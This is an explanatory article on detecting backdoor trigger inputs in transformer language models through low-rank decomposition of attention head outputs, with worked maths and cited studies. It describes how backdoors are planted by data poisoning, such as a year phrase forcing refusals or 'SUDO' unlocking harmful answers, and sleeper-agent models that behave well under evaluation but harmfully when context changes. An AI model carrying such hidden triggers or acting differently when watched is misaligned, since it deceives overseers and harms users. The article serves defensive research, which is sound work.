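# Detecting Backdoor Inputs in Transformers by Low-Rank Decomposition of Attention Head Outputs

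## What is a backdoored transformer, and what does it mean to detect a trigger input?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Language models are exposed because few organisations build one alone. Organisations download models, fine-tune them on outside data and install third-party add-ons, and an attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these steps.

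Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which units called attention heads carry information from one word of the text to another. One proposal for catching a trigger as it arrives is to record the vectors these heads produce and search them for unusual patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This approach is appealing because the defender might not need to know the trigger.

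### A model that refuses when the year is 2024

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples at a poisoning rate of 10%. To poison an example, they put "Current year: 2024" in front of the request and replaced the answer with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." For example, a request for an algorithm for making a scrambled egg normally gets an answer that starts with cracking two eggs into a bowl, but with the phrase in front it gets the refusal. Training minimises the error on the clean and poisoned pairs together, so the model learns to be helpful in general but to refuse when the phrase is present.

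The phrase is the trigger and the refusal is the planted behaviour. Prompts that contain the phrase are trigger inputs, and all others are clean inputs. The attack success rate is the share of trigger inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Yu and colleagues counted a success only when the response contained the fixed refusal sentence. Both models gave that sentence on 100% of 256 trigger inputs and 0% of clean inputs.

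Other backdoors are less reliable. In the same experiments, the word "SUDO" at a random place in the prompt was meant to make the models answer harmful requests, and it worked on 76% of trigger inputs in Llama and 79% in Qwen. Backdoored models rarely show the planted behaviour on clean prompts. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports that, of 75 backdoored models each tested on 1,000 clean prompts, 59 never showed the planted behaviour and none showed it more than five times.

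A trigger sometimes fails to activate the backdoor, so scoring a detector requires deciding whether such inputs count. *ConfGuard* (2025) counts an input as a backdoor sample only if the planted output appears in full. The discussion below uses the simpler convention that any input containing the trigger is a trigger input, whatever the model then does. A detector therefore gets credit for catching a "SUDO" prompt even if the trigger would not have activated the backdoor.

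The year is a troublesome trigger because it looks harmless. It goes back to work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes these as models that behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the context changes, for instance when a different year appears in the system prompt. Triggers can also be a sentence structure or a writing style. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built backdoors with no trigger phrase, in which the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns one particular famous person. A filter for odd words has little to detect in such conversations, which is a reason to look inside the model instead.

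### What an attention head produces

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-2-7B. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer typically consists of an attention block, made up of many heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each position separately.

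Write $X$ for the matrix that enters the attention layer, with one row per token (the residual stream, after a rescaling step). Head $i$ has three learned matrices, which turn every row into a query, a key and a value:

$$Q_i = XW_i^Q, \qquad K_i = XW_i^K, \qquad V_i = XW_i^V.$$

Queries and keys exist only for matching. The larger the dot product between the query at one position and the key at another, the more of the second position's value flows to the first. A softmax turns these products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one in each row:

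$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing with it. In a model that writes from left to right, a mask also sets the weight on all later tokens to zero. The head output is then

$$Z_i = A_iV_i.$$

Each row of $Z_i$ corresponds to one token position and is a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones. Suppose some head puts a weight of 0.7 on "2024" at the last token of the scrambled-egg prompt. Its output there is 0.7 times the value vector of "2024" plus a weighted sum of the other value vectors. Without the year, that 0.7 shifts to other tokens because the weights must sum to one, so the head's output changes even though the request is the same.

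Head outputs are short vectors, 128 numbers in Llama-2-7B. A further learned matrix $W_i^O$ stretches each one to the width of the residual stream, and the attention output is the sum over heads:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_i Z_iW_i^O.$$

Many descriptions concatenate the head outputs and multiply by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the sum, since the large matrix is the $W_i^O$ stacked up. The sum is more useful here because it separates each head's contribution, which a defender can then record, analyse or remove.

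One reason to look for triggers in attention heads is that only the heads move information between positions, while the feed-forward networks process each position separately. Any effect that "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt has on the last position, where the model produces the first word of its answer, must therefore pass through attention heads. But the trigger's contribution may be small compared with everything else the heads carry, and it may be spread across many heads.

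### Three tasks under one name

"Backdoor detection" can mean flagging suspicious inputs while a model is in use, cleaning a training set before training, or deciding whether a trained model has a backdoor. Results for one of these tasks do not automatically apply to another, because the defender has access to different things in each.

**Flagging trigger inputs at run time** is the intended use of head outputs. Each query is judged separately, so a service can keep using a suspect model and divert only the queries that look wrong. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) does this without looking inside the model. It uses speculative decoding, a speed-up in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor fires, the large model moves towards the attacker's answer but the clean draft model does not, so rejections jump.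 The method works poorly when the planted behaviour resembles a normal answer. It did little better than chance on a backdoor that merely steered technology conversations towards a brand.

A detector built on head outputs needs no draft model and could flag an input before the model generates the first word of its answer, but it needs access to the model's internals. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in blanks, justifies this assumption by arguing that the defender usually hosts the model. Its defender can read parameters and intermediate activations but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Some detectors also assume access to trusted clean inputs. Others train a classifier on labelled trigger inputs, which is a much stronger assumption because anyone who has labelled examples of the attack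 has more or less found the trigger already.

**Removing poisoned training examples** happens before the backdoor exists. The defender has the whole dataset, including the attacker's planted answers, which are unmarked. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient for each example, meaning the change to the weights that would make the model fit that example better, and applies a singular value decomposition to it. Poisoned examples tend to spread their gradient over more directions. The filter caught every poisoned example in the reported tests on Llama-2-7B, and the attack success rate after training fell to zero in all 16 settings. On the WebQA question set, however, the scores imply that it also removed about four clean examples for every five poisoned ones. The head-output proposal uses the same decomposition, but GradSentry applies it to a gradient computed from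 a prompt together with its answer, and at run time no answer exists yet.

**Deciding whether a model has a backdoor** is harder in one respect because the defender may have no trigger inputs to compare with clean ones. Auditors must therefore search for a trigger or some other sign of a backdoor. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, inserted 5,486 neutral words one at a time into 80 clean sentences, kept those that flipped a sentiment classifier's output, joined some into phrases, and checked whether the candidates also drew attention weights towards themselves. This method distinguished backdoored from clean BERT models (an older, smaller kind of transformer) with 94% to 97% accuracy. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 candidate tokens by how often each one produced the behaviour of concern, and recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor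 was effective. Both searches were easier because Lyu drew triggers and candidates from word lists of the same origin, and Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to the candidate pool. Their results show that a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but not that an auditor would think to try it.

Auditing methods also vary widely in what they assume the defender can do. *BackFlush* (2026) trains an additional backdoor into both the suspect model and a clean model, then compares them. The suspect's loss starts lower if it already has a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes the defender can only send prompts and read replies.

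| Task | Work | Access to model internals | Trusted clean inputs | Labelled trigger inputs | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging inputs at run time | Wen and colleagues | Not needed | A sample of benign traffic | None | A small draft model |
| Removing training examples | Zhao and colleagues | Yes, for gradients | None | None | None |
| Judging a model | Lyu | Yes, for attention weights | 80 sentences | None | None |
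| Judging a model | Hughes and colleagues | Yes | Prompts that test for the feared behaviour | None | None |

### Counting the alarms

A run-time detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of trigger inputs that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a single pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold.

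Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random trigger input scores higher than a random clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means that trigger inputs usually score lower than clean ones. When Wen and colleagues gave one draft model the same backdoor as the large model, the AUROC fell to 0.085, and reversing the score raised it to 0.915.

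The AUROC does not account for how common trigger inputs are, and in deployment they are presumably very rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the expected number of alarms is 0.99 from the one trigger input and 99.99 from the 9,999 clean inputs, so only about one of roughly 101 alarms is real.

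In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs contain the trigger,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same numbers for a medical test and then considered computer break-ins, assuming that 2 in 100,000 log records showed one. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, the false positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Cutting the true positive rate to 70% lowered that share only to 58%, so when the thing to detect is rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate.

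The same detector's flags would be far more reliable when filtering a training set. If 10% of the examples were poisoned, and the detector flagged 99% of those and 1% of the clean ones, about 92% of the examples it removed would be poisoned.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose a detector scores 1% of clean inputs above every trigger input and the other 99% below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet it cannot catch any trigger inputs without also flagging that 1% of clean inputs. A detector that instead scores 99% of trigger inputs above every clean input, and the remaining 1% below them all, has the same AUROC but can catch 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. Wen and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.974 on their four main backdoors, with false positive rates of 3.3% to 9.7% at a true positive rate of 95%. If 1 input in 10,000 were a trigger input, about one alarm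 in 350 would be real at best, and about one in 1,000 at worst.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending 3% of queries to a slower, trusted model may be practical, but having a person read them probably is not. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an illustration, since an attacker chooses when to use the trigger.

The test set is also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. Wen and colleagues used 300 pairs of clean and trigger prompts for their main results, a normal size for this field. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 300 clean prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level its false positive rate could be as high as 1%, the rate that produced a hundred false alarms for one real one. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm.

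## How is a low-rank decomposition of head outputs turned into a detector?

A threshold needs a score to act on. To get one from head outputs, a defender records one vector per input, fits a decomposition to many such vectors, and measures where each new vector lies relative to the fit. A close published recipe comes from a different problem: Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, applied singular value decomposition to a language model's activations to find hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. For trigger inputs the steps would be:

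1. Choose a layer, a head (or all the heads in the layer) and a token position.
2. Run the model on $n$ inputs and record the head output at that position each time. This gives $n$ vectors of length $d$, where $d$ is 128 for one head of Llama-2-7B.
3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$ and subtract their mean $\mu$ from every row.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, $\tilde H = U\Sigma V^{\top}$.
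5. Keep the first $k$ columns of $V$.
6. For each new input, record the same vector $h$, subtract the same $\mu$, and compute a score from what remains.
7. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on inputs known to be clean.

The columns of $V$ are the singular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The rows vary most along $v_1$, the unit vector that maximises the sum of its squared dot products with the centred rows. That sum equals $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the first singular value, so the variance along $v_1$ is $\sigma_1^2/n$. Each later direction maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all earlier directions. This calculation is called principal component analysis (PCA).

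"Low-rank" refers to the small number of directions kept. Attention outputs are only moderately low-rank themselves. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank, which divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares $p_j$ and then computes

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

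The effective rank equals the full number of directions if all singular values are equal, and is near 1 if one dominates. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096, or roughly 60% of the full dimension, compared with roughly 90% for the residual stream. A detector that keeps ten directions therefore leaves out most of the normal variation. Whether that matters depends on which score the detector uses.

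### Where to record the vector

The last token of the prompt is a natural place to record head outputs, because the model's answer starts there. Chat prompts also tend to end with the same formatting tokens, so differences between the recorded vectors reflect the context more than the final word.

A defender who does not know where the trigger's effect will appear could average over all positions instead, but averaging dilutes a local effect. If the trigger shifts the head output at only one of 50 positions, the average moves by a fiftieth of that shift. Ordinary variation, if it is independent between positions, shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven. Relative to that variation, the shift is then about seven times smaller than it was at its own position.

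In the hallucination work, detection performance depends a good deal on the layer. With Llama-2-7B-chat, Du and colleagues got their best results from layers 8 to 14, and summing the scores of all layers lowered the AUROC on the TruthfulQA question set from 0.786 to 0.658. They chose the layer, $k$ and a cut-off using a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs, but a defender who has never seen the trigger has no equivalent set to tune on.

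*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for backdoored text classifiers by keeping the three layers in which clean inputs of different classes are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This requires no trigger inputs, but it relies on having classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and an open-ended chat model has no obvious equivalent.

Choosing the head is harder still, because Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, and the defender does not know which one to watch. A single head gives short vectors, and a trigger that acts mainly through that head should stand out in them. If the defender ran a separate detector on every head, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, almost every clean input would set off at least one. Holding the overall rate to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per head, and calibrating that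 takes far more clean inputs than most studies use.

Concatenating the outputs of all the heads in a layer avoids the choice, since it gives one vector of 4,096 numbers and one threshold. However, normal variation in the other 31 heads can then obscure an effect confined to one head.

### Three scores and a four-point example

Write $y_j = (h-\mu)\cdot v_j$ for the component of a new vector along the $j$-th singular direction. The projection score adds up the squared components along the directions kept:

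$$P(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j^2.$$

The reconstruction error is the squared length of what remains after removing those directions:

$$R(h) = \Big\lVert (h-\mu) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_jv_j \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{j=k+1}^{d} y_j^2.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, and divides each squared component by the variance of the fitted data along that direction:

$$M^2(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n}.$$

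All three are weighted sums of the same squared components and differ only in which directions they include and how they weight them. Du and colleagues use another weighting, in which each kept component is weighted in proportion to its singular value. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.772 with equal weights to 0.786.

Suppose a head has two output coordinates, and four clean inputs give the outputs $(4,1)$, $(4,-1)$, $(-4,1)$ and $(-4,-1)$. Their mean is zero. The squares in the first column add up to 64 and those in the second to 4, and the two columns are perpendicular, so the singular values are 8 and 2 and the singular directions are the two axes. The variances along them are 16 and 1. If we keep one direction ($k=1$), every clean output has a projection score of 16, a reconstruction error of 1 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of $16/16 + 1/1 = 2$.

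Suppose a new input gives the output $(1,5)$. Its projection score is 1, its reconstruction error is 25, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is $1/16 + 25/1 = 25.06$. The last two are far higher than for any clean output, but a detector that flags large projection scores would rank this output as the least suspicious of the five. Flagging unusually small projection scores would work here only because all four clean outputs lie far out along the first axis. In a realistic sample, many clean outputs fall near the mean along any given direction, so small scores are common.

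The reconstruction error has the opposite weakness, because it ignores distance along the retained axes. An output of $(40,0)$ is ten times further out along the first axis than any clean row, yet its reconstruction error is zero. Its projection score is 1,600 and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves more generally that, for any PCA fit, some points arbitrarily far from all the normal data have zero reconstruction error.

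Engineers who monitor industrial processes deal with this by computing both the reconstruction error and Hotelling's $T^2$, the Mahalanobis sum restricted to the first $k$ directions. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes the two scores as complementary and most efficient when used together. According to *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026), the reconstruction error is the usual default when only one is used, partly because it avoids dividing by variances.

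The choice of $k$ determines which score can detect a trigger. With $k=2$ in the example, every reconstruction error is zero and the projection score is the squared length of the vector, which is 26 for the new output and 17 for the clean rows. The fit now keeps the trigger's direction instead of leaving it in the remainder, so the projection score includes it along with the much larger normal variation along the first axis.

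### What each score assumes

A detector that flags large projection scores works only if trigger inputs lie far out along the directions of greatest variance. There is little reason to expect this when the decomposition is fitted only to clean inputs, since those directions then describe how clean inputs differ from one another.

The reconstruction error instead assumes that clean vectors stay close to a flat $k$-dimensional subspace and that trigger inputs leave it. It also weights all the discarded directions equally. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the probability model behind this, in which the data come from a few hidden Gaussian variables plus noise of the same size in every direction. If the real noise is uneven, the noisiest discarded directions dominate the error and can hide a trigger that acts along a less noisy one.

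Dividing by the variance corrects for uneven noise. It also gives more weight to low-variance directions, which can be useful for detection. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) took an image classifier trained on pictures of animals and vehicles and tested how well Mahalanobis distance flagged photographs of house numbers. The nine highest-variance directions held about 70% of the variance but gave an AUROC of only 0.881. The other 503 gave 0.941, as good as all 512 (0.939), even though they were nearly useless for the classifier's own task, with an accuracy of 20.5% against 94.1% for the first nine. Discarding low-variance directions as noise can therefore be a mistake in detection, although this experiment used whole feature vectors and unfamiliar images, so it does not show where a backdoor's signal lies in a head output.

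Mahalanobis distance treats the clean data as a single ellipsoidal cloud with one mean and one covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances between coordinates). If clean prompts form separate clusters, say cooking questions and programming questions, the mean may lie between them, where there are no clean examples. In the four-point example, an output of $(0,0)$ resembles none of the clean rows, but all three scores give it zero. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi found in their main test that one cloud for all image classes did as well as a separate mean for each class.

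A more serious problem is that the distance adds up every direction, including the many unrelated to the trigger. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) found in simulations that this can mask an outlier. For Gaussian data, the squared distance of a clean vector averages $d$, the number of coordinates. If a trigger shifts one component by five standard deviations, the expected score rises by 25. With two coordinates, as in the example, that is easy to detect. For a head with 128 coordinates, the expected score rises from 128 to 153, but the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 168. For 32 concatenated heads, it rises from 4,096 to 4,121, with a threshold of about 4,310. In both cases the shift would usually go undetected, although a score that used only the right direction would easily catch it.

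Estimating the variances also requires enough clean inputs. After centring, $n$ vectors span at most $n-1$ directions, so the covariance matrix of a single 128-number head output has no inverse unless the defender has at least 129 clean inputs. Concatenated heads need at least 4,097, and a good estimate needs several times more. Hu and colleagues, who assume only a small clean set, use a "shrunk" covariance matrix, which pulls the estimated variances towards a common value and so avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. Shrinkage has a side effect when the vectors are taken after the output projection, as the example below shows.

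### Pooled or trusted fit

A pooled fit computes the decomposition on an unlabelled mixture of clean and trigger inputs. Tran, Li and Madry introduced this idea for backdoors in 2018 as spectral signatures, a method for filtering poisoned images out of training sets. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes the same procedure for models that write code: centre the representations, compute the decomposition, score each example by its alignment with the dominant directions, and treat the highest-scoring examples as poisoned. The original method used only the first singular direction. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) tried one to five directions on the last hidden states of a code model, because additional directions can improve detection there.

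When the decomposition is fitted to a pool of unlabelled clean and trigger inputs, a large projection score can indicate a trigger. If there are enough trigger inputs and they shift the activations strongly enough, they create a leading direction of their own and have large projections onto it. Otherwise the leading directions describe topic, length or language, and the highest scores go to clean inputs that are extreme in those respects. The hallucination detector of Du and colleagues uses a pooled fit and adds a second stage. It splits the unlabelled examples into high and low scorers and trains a small neural network to distinguish the two groups, which worked better than using the projection score directly.

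A trusted fit uses only inputs known to be clean, so reconstruction error or Mahalanobis distance is the natural choice of score. These scores work less well in a pooled fit, because the trigger inputs stretch the distribution they are measured against. For example, adding $(1,5)$ to the four clean rows and refitting lowers its squared Mahalanobis distance from 25.06 to 3.33, while the highest clean value is 2.17.

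The trusted fit has its own weakness because it detects novelty in general. A harmless prompt in a language missing from the clean sample can score as high as a trigger input. The clean sample must therefore cover the service's real traffic, and someone must vouch that it contains no triggers. In a live service where 1 input in 10,000 contains the trigger, an unchecked sample of a few hundred would probably be clean, so avoiding triggers may be easier than covering the traffic. This would no longer hold if an attacker could send many trigger inputs while the defender collects the sample.

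### Setting the threshold

The defender sets the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of clean inputs that were not used to fit the decomposition, because a decomposition reconstructs the data it was fitted to more accurately than new data. In an extreme case, if a defender fits 100 clean vectors of length 4,096 and keeps 99 directions, every fitted vector has a reconstruction error of zero. A threshold based on those errors would flag practically every new input.

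Hu and colleagues therefore split their clean data in two. They fit the detector on one part and set its threshold on the other, aiming to reject 5% of clean inputs. On film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the actual rate was 5.4% for BERT but 9.0% for BART, another older transformer, so setting the threshold on held-out data controlled the rate only approximately.

Industrial monitoring needs less care because it has more data per dimension. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, fits 42 measurements to 3,040 samples of normal operation. It sets the threshold for each score to the larger of the 99th percentile predicted by theory and the 99th percentile of the fitted data. It confirms a fault only when a score stays above its threshold for three samples in a row. A prompt arrives only once, so a detector for trigger inputs cannot reduce its false alarms by waiting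 for more samples.

### Before or after the output projection

The defender can record either the head outputs, before $W^O$, or the attention output, after it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the concatenated head outputs to train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Its reasoning was that $W^O$ is linear, so the same features should appear on either side. This does not hold for singular value decomposition, because it ranks directions by variance and $W^O$ changes the variances.

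Suppose $W^O$ leaves the first coordinate unchanged in the four-point example and multiplies the second by 8. The clean rows become $(\pm4,\pm8)$ and the new output becomes $(1,40)$. The second axis now has the larger singular value, 16 compared with 8, so it becomes the one direction kept.

| Score | Clean rows before $W^O$ | New output before $W^O$ | Clean rows after $W^O$ | New output after $W^O$ |
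|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection score | 16 | 1 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Reconstruction error | 1 | 25 | 16 | 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 25.06 | 2 | 25.06 |

The projection score and the reconstruction error have traded places, although the activations contain exactly the same information as before. Only the Mahalanobis distance is unchanged. This holds for every invertible matrix $W$. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the head outputs, the covariance after the map is $W^{\top}CW$, and

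$$(h-\mu)W\,(W^{\top}CW)^{-1}\,W^{\top}(h-\mu)^{\top} = (h-\mu)\,C^{-1}(h-\mu)^{\top},$$

with $h$ and $\mu$ written as rows. Linear separability survives for a similar reason. If a weight vector $w$ separates trigger inputs from clean ones before the map, $W^{-1}w$ separates them afterwards with the same threshold. A difference in projection scores before and after $W^O$ therefore says nothing by itself about where the model represents the trigger.

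For a single head, $W_i^O$ is a 128-by-4,096 matrix, so it has no ordinary inverse. But if it maps no nonzero vector to zero, it maps the head's 128-dimensional space onto a 128-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and both results hold within that subspace.

Adding up all the heads is riskier because, if two heads write along the same direction of the residual stream, their contributions can cancel, and the combined $W^O$ is then not invertible. Wang and colleagues show how real matrices come close to being non-invertible. The variance of the attention output along a unit direction $e$ is the variance of the concatenated head outputs along $W^Oe$, multiplied by $\lVert W^Oe\rVert^2$, which is very small for some directions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about a quarter of the attention output's singular values were no more than 1% of the largest, while none of the residual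 stream's were that small.

Shrinking the covariance matrix can hide outliers in such directions. Suppose $W^O$ divides the second coordinate of the example by ten, so that the clean rows become $(\pm4,\pm0.1)$ and the new output becomes $(1,0.5)$. The new output's exact squared Mahalanobis distance is still 25.06, against 2 for the clean rows. A simple form of shrinkage adds 1 to each variance. With this change, the new output scores 12.56 before $W^O$, against 1.44 for the clean rows, so it is still easy to detect. After $W^O$ it scores 0.31 against 0.95, so it looks more normal than the clean data. Any detector on concatenated heads with a few hundred clean inputs needs shrinkage or a similar correction, so the exact invariance helps little in practice.

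This favours recording before $W^O$, which also keeps the heads separate, so a defender can trace an alarm to one of them. Recording after $W^O$ captures only what the rest of the model receives from attention. A direction that $W^O$ suppresses can hardly affect the answer through that layer, so including it may add noise. But a detector can use any reliable sign of the trigger, even one that doesn't affect the answer.

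### Keeping positions and layers apart

Reducing each input to one vector discards most of what the heads did. Hu and colleagues recover some of it with a second score, computed from a single input. They stack the changes in activations from each layer to the next into a matrix, apply singular value decomposition, and divide the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. A high ratio means that one direction dominates the changes. They then combine this ratio with the Mahalanobis distance in a weighted sum.

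CP decomposition handles several inputs, positions and features at once. The data form a tensor, here a three-dimensional array $\mathcal{X}$ in which the entry $\mathcal{X}_{itf}$ is the value of feature $f$ at token position $t$ for input $i$. The decomposition approximates it by a sum of $R$ outer products:

$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \mathcal{X}_{itf}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r(i)\,b_r(t)\,c_r(f).$$

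Each component consists of a pattern of features $c_r$, a profile $b_r$ of how strongly that pattern appears at each position, and a weight $a_r(i)$ for each input $i$. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of components $R$ that reproduces it exactly. Layers can replace positions as a dimension of the tensor or be added as a fourth dimension.

In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) applied this decomposition to attention outputs to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They used the input weights $a_r(i)$ as a short description of each prompt and trained ordinary classifiers on them. Their follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), fixed $R$ at 20 and scored each new prompt by projecting its activations onto factors learned earlier. Both versions use the decomposition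 only to produce features and need labelled jailbreaks to train the final classifier.

The alternative is to flatten the tensor into a matrix and use singular value decomposition as before. One way is to put all of an input's positions side by side in one long row. This keeps every number but discards the fact that feature 7 at position 3 and feature 7 at position 4 are the same feature. For prompts of 50 tokens with 4,096 features per token, each singular direction has 204,800 free entries, whereas a CP component describes the same pattern with $50 + 4{,}096 = 4{,}146$. With only a few hundred prompts, the smaller number leaves much less room for overfitting. The other way is to give each token its own row, which preserves the identity of the features but discards the information about which rows belong to the same prompt and their order.

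That structure helps only if the trigger affects the same positions in every prompt. "Current year: 2024" at the start of every prompt does this, so one component can describe its local effect. If "SUDO" is inserted at random places and produces the same feature pattern at 20 different positions across the prompts, an exact CP description of that pattern needs 20 components, which would use all the components available in the 2026 study. A matrix with one row per token can represent the same pattern with a single direction. Prompts of different lengths cause a milder version of this problem, since the defender must pad or cut them to fit the tensor, and the padding determines which tokens line up.

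## When do the leading singular directions point at the trigger?

A pooled fit can reveal a trigger only if at least one of the directions it keeps comes from the trigger rather than from ordinary differences between inputs. This depends on how far the trigger shifts the activations, what share of the inputs contain it, and how much clean activations vary. Work on image classifiers produced an early condition relating these three quantities.

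### The spectral signatures argument

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a method for cleaning poisoned training sets. In one of the paper's attacks, someone adds a small mark to pictures of planes, labels them "bird", and mixes them with the genuine bird pictures. A network trained on this data learns to call marked planes birds. The defender trains a network on the whole suspect training set and computes a pooled fit with $k=1$ on its late-layer activations, separately for each label. The defender then removes the images with the highest projection scores, 1.5 times as many as they think could be poisoned, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

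This can work because the images labelled "bird" now fall into two groups with different means. Training should also push those means apart, since the mark alone is enough to predict the label.

To make this precise, let $D$ be the distribution of clean activations for one label, $W$ the distribution of poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the pool. Let $\mu_F$ be the mean of the pool and $v$ its first singular direction. Tran and colleagues call $D$ and $W$ $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if there is a threshold $t>0$ for which

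$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|(X-\mu_F)\cdot v|>t\,\big]<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|(X-\mu_F)\cdot v|<t\,\big]<\varepsilon.$$

In other words, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean activations lie beyond the threshold, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned activations fall short of it.

Their main lemma gives a sufficient condition. Suppose neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two means. For $\varepsilon<1/2$, the groups are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if

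$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the pool:

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The third is extra variance that appears because the groups have different means, and along the line joining the means it amounts to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The leading direction $v$ has the most variance of all, so it must have at least that much. Variation within the groups supplies at most $\sigma^2$ of it, and the rest has to come from the third term. This gives

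$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

When the lemma's condition holds, the subtracted term is at most a third of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, so $(v\cdot\Delta)^2$ is at least $4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. The two means are therefore at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of either group lies further than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its own mean, so a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group. This sketch uses distances from the clean mean, but the actual score uses distances from the pooled mean, which lies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the poisoned mean. The difference is negligible only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

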